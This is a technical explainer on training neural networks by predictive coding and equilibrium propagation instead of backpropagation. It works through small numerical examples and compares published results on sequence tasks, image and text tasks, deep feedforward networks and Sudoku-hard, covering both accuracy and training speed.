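BPTT, truncated BPTT and the implicit gradient all need a backward calculation after the model runs. Predictive coding instead runs the model again with the target attached. Training holds the input and target fixed, lets the activities between them settle to values that balance the two, and then changes each weight according to the prediction error that remains at the units it connects.

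The idea goes back to Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex, a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and only the prediction errors travel upwards. Whittington and Bogacz applied the method to labelled data in 2017, according to *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024). With labelled data, the predictions run from the input towards the output, as in an ordinary network.

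### Activities, errors and energy

Each layer holds an activity a and an error ε. The previous layer predicts the activity, and the error is the difference between the actual activity and the prediction:

ε = a − f(w × previous activity)

The energy is half the sum of the squared errors in all layers. Training on one example takes four steps:

1. Set the first layer to the input and fix (clamp) the last layer to the target.
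2. Run an ordinary forward pass to give the hidden layers their starting activities. Every hidden error is then zero, and the energy equals the squared-error loss at the output.
3. Keep the weights fixed and let the hidden activities descend the energy until they stop changing. This is the relaxation.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the error at its output end times the activity at its input end (and the slope of f).

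During relaxation, each hidden activity changes by

−γ (ε − w f′ ε_next)

where γ is a step size, ε_next is the error of the following layer, w is the weight between the two layers and f′ is the slope of f. The first term pulls the activity towards its prediction. The second moves it to where it would predict the following layer better.

Take a chain with an input of 1, one hidden unit, one output and a target of 3. Both weights are 1 and f does nothing, so the forward pass gives 1 at the hidden unit and predicts 1 at the output. With γ = 0.25, relaxation goes as follows:

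| Relaxation step | Hidden activity | Hidden error | Output error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.063 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.016 |
| Settled | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The error starts entirely at the output and ends up shared between the two units. The first weight then rises in proportion to 1 × 1 = 1, and the second in proportion to 1 × 2 = 2.

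Changing a weight also changes where the activities settle, but the rule can ignore this. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) explain why in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. At the settled state, the slope of the energy with respect to every hidden activity is zero, so a small shift in the activities leaves the energy unchanged to first order. Only the weight's direct effect on the energy remains, and that depends on the two quantities at its ends.

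This procedure doesn't need a stored trajectory, since relaxation overwrites the activities as it goes. It doesn't need a separate backward pass either, because the updates that change the activities also spread the error. In predictive coding, all layers can update their weights at the same time, whereas in backpropagation a layer can't compute its weight update until all later layers have finished. The errors still travel back through the same weights that carry the predictions forward, which is why w appears in the activity update.

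However, standard predictive coding needs many relaxation steps for every weight update. An incremental variant updates the weights after each relaxation step instead of waiting for the activities to settle. After training, the output is no longer clamped, so the lowest energy is zero. In a feedforward network, a single forward pass produces the activities that reach this minimum, so the trained network can be run in the usual way.

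### When the update equals backpropagation

In the small chain, backpropagation would raise both weights in proportion to 2, whereas predictive coding raised them in proportion to 1 and 2 respectively. The updates differ because backpropagation descends the ordinary loss, while predictive coding descends the settled energy. For this chain, the settled energy equals the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w₂², where w₂ is the second weight. Both functions are zero when the answer is right, but a larger w₂ can also lower the settled energy by increasing the divisor.

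The two updates agree exactly under the fixed-prediction assumption, which Potter and Rhodes take from work by Millidge and colleagues. This assumption holds every prediction, and every derivative of a prediction, at its forward-pass value during relaxation. In the chain, the output error stays at 2. The hidden activity moves until its error is also 2, which happens when the activity reaches 3, and both weights change in proportion to 2. The drawback is that the activities no longer descend the energy that defines the method.

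Instead of clamping the output to the target, training can leave the output free to move and add β times the loss to the energy. When β is small, this pulls the output weakly towards the target. In the chain, the error at both units becomes 2β/(1 + 2β). With β = 0.01, dividing the weight changes by β gives 1.961 and 1.999, close to backpropagation's 2 and 2. As β grows without limit, the output approaches the target and the errors approach 1, their value with the clamped output. Kerjan and colleagues use the weak pull for feedforward networks and note that its gradient approaches backpropagation's as β goes to 0.

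The scaling of the weights can also produce agreement. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) analyse linear residual networks with random weights and find a regime in which the settled energy converges to the squared-error loss. In the chain, this corresponds to a w₂ near zero, where the divisor 1 + w₂² is almost 1.

Van Zwol and colleagues review experiments in which ordinary predictive coding did somewhat better than backpropagation when it learned from one example at a time or from few examples. They link this to how predictive coding first moves the activities to where they should be, then changes the weights to keep them there.

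### Why errors fade in deep networks

Predictive coding networks do worse with more than about seven layers, according to Salvatori and Forasassi, because the energy stays concentrated near the output and the early layers get almost no learning signal.

After the forward pass, all the error is at the output. Each relaxation step moves the error back one more layer, and the first signal to reach a layer has been multiplied by γ once for every layer it crossed. In a chain with all weights equal to 1 and γ = 0.1, the first signal to reach the layer seven back from the output is one ten-millionth of the output error. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so a change this small may be lost to rounding.

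Given enough steps, the error in this chain would spread evenly over all the layers. The number of steps needed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the energy's largest curvature to its smallest. The direction with the largest curvature limits the step size, so the activities converge slowly along the direction with the smallest. For the chain with unit weights, the condition number is about 6 with 3 hidden layers, 25 with 7 and 414 with 31.

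In wider networks, Innocenti and colleagues found that this ratio grows with width and especially with depth, and that it rises further during training. Using the Adam optimiser for the activities did not help. They also warn that the activities may still be far from the settled state when they have almost stopped moving.

Innocenti and colleagues identify another problem, which also affects backpropagation. Depending on the architecture, the activities in the forward pass shrink towards zero or grow enormously with depth. Their remedy, μPC, multiplies each hidden layer's output by a constant that decreases with width and depth. This stabilises the forward pass but leaves the relaxation badly conditioned. μPC still trained fully connected residual networks with up to 128 layers on simple image tasks, and they conclude that the forward pass was the more important problem.

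The update order of the activities also matters. Kerjan and colleagues relax all the even-numbered layers, then all the odd-numbered ones, with a step size of 1. The error then crosses two layers per iteration without repeatedly shrinking by γ, and it reached the input of their 10-layer network in about five iterations. Updating all the layers at once did not work well.

These problems are serious for a recurrent reasoning model. Unrolling it would give a chain of 42 or more layers, and errors would fade along that chain if it were trained by predictive coding. Training would also have to store an activity for every layer at every step, so memory would again grow with the number of steps. Recurrent versions of predictive coding therefore avoid unrolling. Those for sequences relax the activities one step at a time, and those for a fixed input relax the activities of a recurrent loop.

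### One step at a time over a sequence

Temporal predictive coding trains models that read a new input at every step. At step t, the recurrent network predicts the next state, μ, from the new input and the previous state. Relaxation then looks for a state z that stays close to this prediction and also explains the target y through the output layers g. With a single output layer, the energy is

½(z − μ)² + ½(y − g(z))²

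Once z has settled, the model uses its error z − μ to update the recurrent weights. It then moves on to the next step and does not return to this one.

Potter and Rhodes show that the plain form of this method assigns credit like truncated BPTT with a gradient horizon of 1. The energy at step t depends on the recurrent weights only through the prediction μ, which is computed with the previous state held fixed. The update therefore includes a weight's effect in the current step but not its effect on the previous state.

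The running example, with w = 0.5, x = 1, four steps and a target of 3 for the last state, shows the omission. The fourth step receives a state of 1.75 and predicts 1.875. If the state is itself the answer and the predictions stay fixed during relaxation, the output error is 3 − 1.875 = 1.125, and the state's error settles at the same value. The weight update is 1.125 × 1.75 = 1.969, which is the one-step gradient with its sign reversed, while BPTT gives an update of 3.094.

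RTRL's influence matrix supplies the missing part. In the example, this matrix is a single number, equal to 2 after the third step. Multiplying it by the Jacobian of 0.5 and the error of 1.125 gives the missing 1.125, and 1.969 + 1.125 = 3.094. Potter and Rhodes add this historic term to the update at every step and call the result tPC-RTRL.

RTRL carries credit across time, but a model with several output layers still has to send the error back through them at each step, usually by backpropagation. Predictive coding replaces that backward pass with local errors, but it doesn't track how earlier steps used the weights, so combining it with RTRL is useful.

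Potter and Rhodes prove that the updates, added up over the sequence, equal the exact BPTT gradient for a model with one recurrent layer under three assumptions:

- **Convergence.** Relaxation settles completely at every step.
- **Fixed predictions.** The output layers satisfy the fixed-prediction assumption.
- **Predicted states passed on.** The next step receives the prediction μ, not the relaxed state.

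Without the fixed predictions, the state in the example settles at 2.438, halfway between 1.875 and 3. The error is then 0.563, half its former value, and the update is 1.547. The update has the right direction but the wrong size. In a real network with its own output layers, the direction would change too.

The last assumption affects what the model learns to do without corrections. If the relaxed state of 2.438 were passed to the next step, the recurrent network would start from a state that already contains information about the target. Potter and Rhodes tried this on their drone data. The training loss fell well below that of the standard version, but predictions made without corrections became much worse, probably because relaxation kept repairing the recurrent network's mistakes, so training did not teach it to avoid them.

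Their main experiments enforce only this last assumption. Full convergence would take too much computation, and fixed predictions would stop the relaxed state from being an estimate of the hidden state given the data. They want to keep that estimate because it lets a trained model correct itself when a measurement arrives. They chose the number of relaxation steps and the momentum so that, on one batch before any training, the update pointed in nearly the same direction as the BPTT gradient. One relaxation step was enough for copying delayed digits, and two were enough for modelling text.

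The remaining differences were mostly in the size of the updates, which were smaller in layers further from the output. Adam's rescaling compensates for most of this. The close agreement with BPTT that Potter and Rhodes report therefore applies to relaxation settings tuned to imitate BPTT and an optimiser that tolerates errors of scale. It doesn't show that the proof's conditions hold in practice.

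The method allows the input to be the same at every step, so in principle it could train a reasoning model. But as with RTRL alone, the influence matrix would be far too large for a puzzle whose cells have to affect one another.

### Equilibrium propagation on a fixed input

For a model that settles on a fixed input, equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, estimates the gradient by comparing two settled states:

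1. Hold the input fixed and let the activities relax until they stop changing. This is the free phase, and it ends at the free equilibrium.
2. Add β times the loss to the energy, where β is small, and let the activities relax again from where they are. This is the nudged phase.
3. For each weight, take the slope of the energy at the nudged state minus its slope at the free state, and divide by β.

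In predictive coding, the free equilibrium normally has zero energy, so all its errors are zero. Each slope has an error as a factor, so the slopes at the free equilibrium are also zero, and the estimate needs only the nudged state.

The running example can now use this method. The prediction for the state z is wz + x, its error is z − wz − x, and the energy is

½(z − wz − x)²

With w = 0.5 and x = 1, the energy is zero at z = 2, the fixed point. The target is 3 and the loss is ½(z − 3)², so the nudged phase minimises

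½(0.5z − 1)² + β × ½(z − 3)²

With β = 0.01, the state moves from 2 to 2.038 and the error is 0.0192. The slope of the energy with respect to w is minus the error times the state, or −0.0392. Dividing by β gives a gradient estimate of −3.920, compared with the exact implicit gradient of −4. With β = 0.1, the state moves to 2.286 and the estimate is −3.265.

Predictive coding produces the inverse in the implicit gradient without computing it explicitly. The energy has a curvature of (1 − w)² = 0.25 in z, and the loss pulls on z with a force of about β × 1, so z moves by about β/0.25 = 4β. The prediction error is 1 − w = 0.5 times that displacement, or 2β. Multiplying this error by the state, 2, and dividing by β gives 4. The displacement includes a division by (1 − w)², and the prediction error multiplies it by 1 − w, which leaves the single division by 1 − w in the implicit formula.

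A stronger pull gives a worse estimate because the state moves further from where the gradient applies. A negative β, which pushes the state away from the target, errs in the other direction, so averaging the two cancels much of the bias:

| Strength | Pull towards the target | Push away from it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.265 | −4.444 | −3.855 |
| 0.01 | −3.920 | −4.080 | −4.000 |

This average is the centred scheme. Its bias generally shrinks with β², rather than with β as for a single pull, but it needs another nudged phase. A random scheme uses one nudged phase per example and picks the sign of β at random, so the biases partly cancel over many examples. Partially clamping the output, by moving it a fraction of the way to the target, looks similar, but Kerjan and colleagues point out that the resulting updates generally don't follow the gradient of any loss, even when the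 fraction is tiny.

A very small β also causes problems, because computing the estimate involves dividing by β. Suppose the nudged phase stops early and leaves the state wrong by 0.001. With β = 0.01, the estimate is off by about 0.1. With β = 0.0001, it is off by about 10, which can reverse its sign. Salvatori and Forasassi prove a bound in which the error from unfinished relaxation is inversely proportional to β.

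States that settle slowly make both problems worse. With w = 0.99, the fixed point is 100 and the curvature of the energy is only 0.0001. If the target is 101, the exact gradient is −10,000. A pull of β = 0.01 is 100 times that curvature, so it moves the state almost all the way to the target, and the estimated gradient is about −100.

Relaxation also becomes very slow as w approaches 1. If each step moves z by the negative slope of the energy, with a step size of 1, the distance from the fixed point is multiplied by 1 − (1 − w)² at each step, compared with w for plain iteration of the update. Reducing the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 24 relaxation steps at w = 0.5, 687 at 0.9 and about 69,000 at 0.99, while plain iteration takes 10, 66 and 688. A model with one number could use a larger step, but a real network can't because its energy is steep in some directions.

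### The circular predictive coding network

Salvatori and Forasassi combine these parts in the circular predictive coding network. They close a short chain of hidden layers into a loop by making its first and last layers the same layer. The input enters at this shared layer, and the output layer reads the answer from it. The error travels around a loop of at most four hidden layers, whereas an ordinary deep network has to send it through every layer it uses. The circular network's effective depth depends on how long the activities relax.

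The running example is the smallest possible loop, with one unit that predicts itself. Its nudged relaxation moves z in the direction

−ε + wε + β(3 − z)

The first term pulls z towards its prediction, the second is the error that returns around the loop, and the third is the pull from the target. In the full network, the shared layer has the same three terms, with Jacobians in place of w. The other layers have only the first two.

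For Sudoku, the loop has four activity layers. Two belong to a part that mixes information across the 81 cells, and two to a part that updates each cell separately. One inference step goes once around the loop, setting each activity to its prediction. The energy is zero only when every activity equals its prediction. Following the predictions around the loop then gives z = f(z, x), so the zero-energy state is the fixed point of a deep equilibrium model (DEQ) with the same layers.

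Their first theorem is about inference. If every map between neighbouring layers is a contraction, the energy has exactly one stationary point, which has zero energy and coincides with the fixed point of the DEQ. If the maps are also smooth, continuous relaxation converges to this point from any starting state.

In the free phase, relaxation can't get stuck at a state where some errors remain. At a stationary point, each layer's error equals the next layer's error multiplied by a Jacobian that shrinks it. Applying this relation all the way around the loop would make any nonzero error smaller than itself, so every error must be zero.

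The condition applies to each map separately, which is stricter than requiring the whole loop to be a contraction. A contracting loop has a single fixed point, but the energy could still have other stationary points where errors remain. This could happen because the layers don't agree with one another during relaxation, and the product of their Jacobians at these mismatched activities can differ from the Jacobian of the loop.

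The second theorem is that, under the same conditions and if both phases are solved exactly, the equilibrium-propagation estimate approaches the implicit gradient of the DEQ as β goes to 0. The formal version doesn't require contraction, only a free equilibrium with zero energy where the loop's Jacobian J has no eigenvalue equal to 1, so I − J is invertible.

Salvatori and Forasassi found numerically that, in small networks, the gradients from BPTT agreed with those from equilibrium propagation only when BPTT unrolled enough steps to reach the fixed point. Comparing the accuracy of the two methods therefore also compares training a state reached after a fixed number of steps with training an equilibrium.

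The larger models do not meet the contraction condition. Strict contraction limits what a network can compute, so Salvatori and Forasassi use the theory as a guide and check whether the free phase ends near zero energy, whether that state is stable, and whether the gradient estimate agrees with the implicit gradient. Training adjusts a limit on the weights of their standard Sudoku model to keep the loop's spectral radius near 1.25, which is too high for plain iteration to converge.

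The running example shows why such a model can still work. With w = −1.25 and x = 1, plain iteration gives 0, 1, −0.25, 1.31 and −0.64, and the swings keep growing. The energy still has a single minimum, at 0.444, and relaxation with a small enough step reaches it. Averaging each new state with the old one also approaches this minimum, giving 0, 0.5, 0.438 and 0.445. Salvatori and Forasassi use the same averaging when they test the Sudoku model, to remove an oscillation that repeats every two steps.

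Without contraction, a puzzle may have several equilibria, and the starting state determines which one the model reaches. The model always starts from zero. Training also leaves out puzzles whose free phase has not converged, since the estimate is unreliable for them.

In practice, the model rarely relaxes by plain gradient descent. The free phase uses Anderson acceleration, as DEQs do, which is valid because only the final state matters. It stores up to 13 recent states, so memory does not grow with the number of steps. For language models built on a Transformer block, the nudged phase was too slow, so Salvatori and Forasassi replaced it with an approximate solution of a linear equation. That takes 150 to 400 iterations, each with a Hessian-vector product. This resembles a DEQ's backward solve, although each product still connects only neighbouring layers.

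An adjustment for image models feeds the output layer the average of the last two layers in the loop. The pull from the target then enters at two places, which further shortens the path of the error. The adjustment changes only the nudged phase and leaves the loop's free equilibrium unchanged.

### Stages with their own supervision

The standard circular network has to solve a whole puzzle in one relaxation. The recursive version divides the work into stages, following HRM and TRM. All stages share the same weights. At each stage:

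1. The network receives the puzzle and the previous stage's answer, which is the settled state of the shared layer. A trained matrix feeds this answer into the same layer. At the first stage the answer is zero.
2. The activities relax, starting from the settled state of the previous stage.
3. Two nudged phases, with positive and negative β, estimate the gradient.
4. The weights change, and the settled state and answer go on to the next stage as constants.

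Each stage therefore corresponds to a supervision step. The previous answer is a fixed input while a stage relaxes, so the two theorems apply to each stage separately. As in TRM, no gradient passes from one stage to an earlier one. Within a stage, however, the circular network estimates the implicit gradient, which accounts for the whole settling process, whereas TRM differentiates its last seven network updates.

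Each training batch runs for a random number of stages between 4 and 16. From the fifth stage on, the nudged phases use only half of the batch, and three quarters of that half are puzzles the model had not solved at the previous stage. Selecting unsolved puzzles requires the correct answers, so it is possible only in training. The first free phase takes 600 solver steps and later ones take 80, while the nudged phases take 500, so most of the computation at a typical stage goes into estimating the gradient.

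Salvatori and Forasassi kept several parts of TRM, including the weight average and the update after every stage. They dropped learned halting and the recursions TRM runs without gradients. When they supervised only the last stage, the chain collapsed after five stages. This is further evidence that frequent supervision matters even when no error signal passes backwards between stages.

Only the output layer, a single linear layer with normalisation, learns from the ordinary gradient of the loss, taken at the free equilibrium. Everything in the loop, including the layer that encodes the puzzle, learns from the difference between nudged states.

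## Unrolled backpropagation and predictive coding compared on accuracy and speed

A fair comparison of two learning rules uses the same network, starting weights, data and number of updates for both, with equal effort put into tuning each. Comparing speed also requires the same hardware and equally good software.

Two sets of experiments on recurrent networks come close to this standard, one by Potter and Rhodes on sequences and one by Salvatori and Forasassi on fixed inputs. Three others compare predictive coding with ordinary backpropagation in feedforward networks, which have no loop but show how well learning from local errors works in deep networks. Kerjan and colleagues worked at the largest scale. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) trained networks of 5 to 15 layers and timed them. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks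 via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) studied how the starting activities affect the number of relaxation steps.

| Experiment | Network | Baseline | Does only the rule differ? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and Rhodes | Recurrent, new input at every step | BPTT | Yes, with relaxation tuned to imitate BPTT | None |
| Salvatori and Forasassi, text | Recurrent, fixed input | Implicit gradient | Yes, apart from the solvers | Both rules |
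| Salvatori and Forasassi, images | Recurrent, fixed input | Implicit gradient | Nearly | None |
| Salvatori and Forasassi, Sudoku | Recurrent, fixed input | None | No comparison | Predictive coding only |
| Kerjan and colleagues | Feedforward | Backpropagation | Yes | None |
| Qi and colleagues | Feedforward | Backpropagation | Nearly, with unequal tuning ranges | Both rules |
| Pinchetti and colleagues | Feedforward | Backpropagation | Nearly, with differently arranged batches | Counted operations |

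Only one recurrent network has times for both predictive coding and backpropagation. Its backpropagation baseline uses the implicit gradient, so the time unrolled BPTT would take on that network can only be estimated.

### Sequences

Potter and Rhodes trained the same network with four rules: BPTT, one-step BPTT (which detaches the state at every step), temporal predictive coding, and temporal predictive coding with RTRL. For each random seed, all four started from the same weights.

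The comparison used four tasks. In the copy task, the network reads 30 random digits and outputs each one 10 steps after reading it. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it predicts the next byte of text. The third task is English-to-French translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In the fourth, the network predicts two seconds of a small drone's motion from its propeller speeds, on a type of flight path not included in training.

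| Task | BPTT | Predictive coding with RTRL | One-step BPTT | Predictive coding without RTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, accuracy | 99.99% | 99.99% | 39.76% | 39.79% |
| WikiText-103, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.895 | 1.895 | 2.051 | 2.054 |
| Translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 20.29 | 20.23 | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| Drone, mean position error | 0.505 m | 0.506 m | 0.578 m | 0.556 m |

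The learning rules that do well are the ones that assign credit to earlier time steps. Predictive coding without RTRL does about as badly as one-step BPTT, and adding RTRL makes it as good as full BPTT. The gap between the two groups is wide in copying and in translation, where the network must read the whole English sentence before it produces any French, and much narrower on WikiText-103 and the drone. The translation scores come from one run per rule and the others from five.

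This is a mild test of predictive coding itself. RTRL carries credit across time exactly, so the local errors only have to cross the output layers (one in the copy task, two in the others) and have little chance to fade. Potter and Rhodes used one relaxation step for copying, two for each language task and three for the drone.

Several other choices bring the method closer to BPTT. The weight updates compare the relaxed activities with the predictions from the forward pass, a convention that Potter and Rhodes take from Qi and colleagues. In both language tasks, the layer that turns bytes or tokens into vectors came from a separate BPTT run and stayed frozen, so predictive coding did not train all the weights.

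After training, relaxation could also correct the drone model's recurrent state from occasional observations, which an ordinary forward pass can't do. Potter and Rhodes gave the trained model the drone's true state at intervals and let it relax to a recurrent state consistent with both the observation and its own prediction. Without corrections, the position error at the end of the two seconds was 0.805 metres. With a correction every 10 steps, it fell to 0.402 metres, compared with 0.560 when they reset the recurrent state from the observation instead. With a correction every 100 steps, the errors were close, at 0.676 metres for relaxation and 0.708 for resetting. Each correction took 100 relaxation steps. Potter and Rhodes tested only models trained with predictive coding and RTRL, but the procedure needs only the trained weights, so a network trained by BPTT might benefit too.

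### Images and text on a fixed input

The circular networks of Salvatori and Forasassi settle while their input stays fixed, as a reasoning model does. For each network, they trained a deep equilibrium model with the same layers, using the implicit gradient. The image tasks were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet32, which contains ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The text tasks were TinyStories, which contains simple stories, and WikiText-103.

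| Dataset | Circular network | Circular network, output reads two layers | Equilibrium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 91.42 ± 0.71% | 93.54 ± 0.11% | 91.84 ± 0.09% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.48 ± 0.12% | 72.38 ± 0.11% | 70.81 ± 0.07% |
| ImageNet32, accuracy | 37.43 ± 0.24% | 39.31 ± 0.24% | 39.15 ± 0.10% |
| TinyStories, perplexity | 12.96 ± 0.64 | not tested | 13.33 ± 0.39 |
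| WikiText-103, perplexity | 110.83 ± 0.53 | not tested | 112.59 ± 0.85 |

On images, Salvatori and Forasassi's results don't show which method was more accurate, because they give one equilibrium-model score per dataset without saying whether the output layer read one layer of the loop or two. Reading two layers instead of one added about 2 points, a gain they attribute to the architecture and not the learning rule. Predictive coding trailed by 0.3 to 1.7 points if the equilibrium model's output layer read one layer, and led by 0.2 to 1.7 points if it read two.

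The image scores are also inflated, because Salvatori and Forasassi set aside no validation images and report the best test accuracy that each run reached at any epoch. The inflation is greater when accuracy fluctuates more from epoch to epoch. The equilibrium models followed the same training recipe as the circular ones, which may favour the circular ones if the recipe was tuned for them.

The text comparison is cleaner because it uses the final weights of three runs per rule, with the same data, optimiser and starting weights. On WikiText-103, predictive coding did slightly better on every seed. On TinyStories, the difference was smaller than the spread between seeds. The models are small, with 8.7 million weights and a context of 128 tokens. Their perplexities are per word fragment, so they are not comparable with the word-level figures that researchers usually report for WikiText-103.

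None of these baselines is BPTT, which gives the same gradient only if it unrolls enough steps to reach the fixed point. On simple images, small trained models of this kind took about 10 to 20 sweeps (passes around the loop) to settle, and on 4×4 Sudokus they took 40 to 60. BPTT with a horizon as short as TRM's would therefore give a different gradient on such a network.

In tests on small networks, equilibrium propagation matched the implicit gradient well only when the nudging strength β was small. The Sudoku models used β values of 0.02 and 0.166, but the larger image models used values between 2.2 and 3.4, so the agreement in small networks may not extend to the image models. However, β values are hard to compare across tasks because their effect depends on how the software scales the loss.

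### Depth in feedforward networks

For feedforward networks the baseline is ordinary backpropagation, and the main question is whether the errors reach the early layers. Qi and colleagues show how badly standard predictive coding can fail and how much two changes help. The first gives each layer a larger relaxation step when the error first reaches it. The second, a convention Potter and Rhodes also adopted, measures errors against the forward-pass predictions when the weights are updated.

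| Network and data | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, CIFAR-10 | 89.43% | 87.98% | 89.45% |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 89.91% | 84.62% | 90.08% |
| 10 layers, CIFAR-10 | 92.21% | 72.75% | 92.07% |
| 15 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 53.21% | 22.91% | 53.04% |

The last row uses a modified batch normalisation for predictive coding that stops the layer statistics from updating during relaxation. At that depth, neither the larger step (17.95%) nor the new weight update (28.64%) is enough alone.

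The tuning may have favoured predictive coding. Qi and colleagues searched over learning rates up to 0.03 for predictive coding but only up to 0.0003 for backpropagation, and they report the best test accuracy of each run. These choices matter little for the collapse of the standard method, but they could explain differences of a fraction of a point in the last column.

Kerjan and colleagues tuned the two rules more evenly. They first chose the settings that both rules share, such as the learning rate and batch size, and then the ones that only equilibrium propagation needs. With a 5-layer network, the two rules were practically equal. Both had an error rate of 30.1% on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet32 the error rate was 60.0% for equilibrium propagation and 59.8% for backpropagation.

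A gap between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation appeared on full-size ImageNet. A 10-layer network trained by equilibrium propagation had a top-5 error (how often the right class was missing from its five best guesses) of 13.23%, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. The top-1 errors were 33.81% and 32.35%. Using one nudged phase of random sign, instead of one in each direction, raised the top-5 error to 14.02% but roughly halved the running time. Adding skip connections, which let some layers pass their output past the next ones, left the gap about the same.

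The circular network avoids such depth by relaxing a short loop, so these results raise more concern about unrolled predictive coding than about the circular kind.

### Sudoku-hard

For Sudoku, Salvatori and Forasassi compare their standard and recursive circular networks only with each other, not with a version trained by backpropagation. Both were trained on Sudoku-hard's 180,000 training puzzles. The recursive network does better with a tenth of the weights.

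| | Standard | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.1 million | 105,000 |
| Solved in one attempt | 68.2% | 85.7% |
| Solved with 1,024 attempts | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Longest chains of deductions, one attempt | 18% | 45% |
| Longest chains of deductions, 1,024 attempts | 87% | 95% |

A chain's length is the number of rounds a simple reference solver needs to solve the puzzle. In each round, the solver fills every cell that either of two elementary rules determines. If the rules determine no cells, it receives one correct digit. The rows for the longest chains cover puzzles that take 15 rounds or more.

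The extra attempts come from relabelling the digits. Swapping the 3s and 8s, for example, gives a puzzle with the same logic, but a trained network may handle it differently. Salvatori and Forasassi solved each puzzle under 1,024 relabellings, translated the answers back, and kept the one in which the network was most confident. This selection uses neither the solution nor the rules of Sudoku, and it scored within 0.2 points of a method that always picks a correct answer when there is one. The 1,024-attempt scores come from a sample of 5,000 test puzzles and the single-attempt scores from all 18,000.

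By their count, one attempt by the recursive network takes about 24 billion multiply-adds, so 1,024 attempts take about 25 trillion. The 99.3% figure is therefore what the network can reach with a very large amount of computation per puzzle.

In the closest result for unrolled backpropagation on the same data, the recurrent relational network of Palm and colleagues solved 94.1% of the hardest puzzles, those with 17 givens, in a single attempt. The recursive circular network's 85.7% is an average over puzzles with 17 to 34 givens, most of them easier. BPTT thus has the better single-attempt score on this dataset, but the architectures differ in an important way. Palm and colleagues built the rows, columns and boxes into the network as connections between cells, whereas the circular network receives each cell's row, column and box as input and has to learn which cells constrain each other.

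It is tempting to set the 85.7% beside TRM's 87.4%, but TRM's score is on Sudoku-Extreme, and almost everything about the two tests differs:

- **Difficulty.** The two elementary rules alone complete 88.5% of the Sudoku-hard test puzzles. A solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on an average Sudoku-Extreme puzzle.
- **Training data.** The circular network learned from 180,000 different puzzles and TRM from 1,000, although both trained on shuffled versions as well.
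- **Size.** TRM has about 50 times as many weights.
- **Attempts.** TRM's score is for one attempt. The 99.3% belongs beside results such as the Equilibrium Reasoner's 99.8%, which also chose among many runs, but again on the harder dataset.

The easier puzzles and larger training set favour the circular network, while its small size puts it at a disadvantage. Adjusting the published scores cannot separate these effects from the effect of the learning rule. Separating them would require training a circular network on Sudoku-Extreme, or a TRM on Sudoku-hard, with one attempt per puzzle.

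### Relaxation steps and training times

A weight update in the recursive Sudoku network takes 1,100 steps in the first stage and 580 in a later one, even if the two 500-step nudged phases run in parallel. A TRM update takes 21 forward passes through the network and 7 backward passes.

A full training run makes about 55,800 updates, or roughly 35 million sequential steps. It took 7.3 hours on one H100, about 0.47 seconds per update. The standard network trained in 0.95 hours, but it made only 7,750 updates, each with 150 steps to settle and 5 in the nudged phases. There is no backpropagation time to compare with these figures, and TRM's training time of up to 36 hours is not directly comparable because it is for a larger network, a different dataset and a slower GPU.

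The language models provide a matched timing. Each run made 20,000 updates on one H100, with the same loop and the same data.

| | Predictive coding | Equilibrium model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1.8 hours | 0.25 hours | 7.2 |
| WikiText-103 | 3.8 hours | 0.25 hours | 15.2 |

The equilibrium model ran 30 forward sweeps and 25 iterations to solve for its gradient. Predictive coding settled in 20 solver steps, but then needed 150 iterations on TinyStories and 400 on WikiText-103 to find the nudged states. With only 150 iterations on WikiText-103, the states stopped converging after a few thousand updates and training stalled. The slow part of predictive coding is therefore finding the nudged states, which replaces the backward pass. One reason is that relaxation needs more steps than plain iteration, as in the one-number example.

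BPTT through the same 30 sweeps would need 30 backward steps instead of the 25 iterations, with about the same work in each. It would probably take about as long as the equilibrium model, which would make predictive coding an estimated 7 to 15 times slower than BPTT here too. BPTT would also have to store all 30 sweeps.

Qi and colleagues measured the time for one epoch in feedforward networks, also on an H100.

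| Network and data | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | With both changes | Ratio, standard to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, CIFAR-10 | 1.16 s | 2.59 s | 2.37 s | 2.2 |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 s | 3.75 s | 3.58 s | 2.9 |
| 10 layers, CIFAR-100 | 2.03 s | 10.38 s | 10.88 s | 5.1 |
| 15 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 9.40 s | 79.61 s | 77.58 s | 8.5 |

The ratio grows with depth because these runs use as many relaxation steps as layers, and the software updates the layers one after another within each step. The method itself allows the layers to update simultaneously. Predictive coding's total time therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth in these runs, while backpropagation's grows in proportion to depth. Qi and colleagues consider the software the larger problem.

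### Why backpropagation sets a floor

To estimate how long each method would take on hardware that could update all the layers at once, Pinchetti and colleagues count the matrix multiplications that must happen one after another. In a network with L layers, backpropagation needs L for the forward pass and L − 1 for the backward pass, or 2L − 1 in total. Each relaxation step needs two, one to compute the predictions and one to send the errors back, so T steps need 2T.

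In predictive coding, the error starts at the output and moves back one layer per step, so training the first layer of an L-layer network takes at least L steps. Each step takes two multiplications, and the forward pass that sets the starting activities takes another L. A 10-layer network therefore needs at least 30 multiplications, compared with 19 for backpropagation. Pinchetti and colleagues say that researchers typically use about five steps per layer, which would bring the total to about 110.

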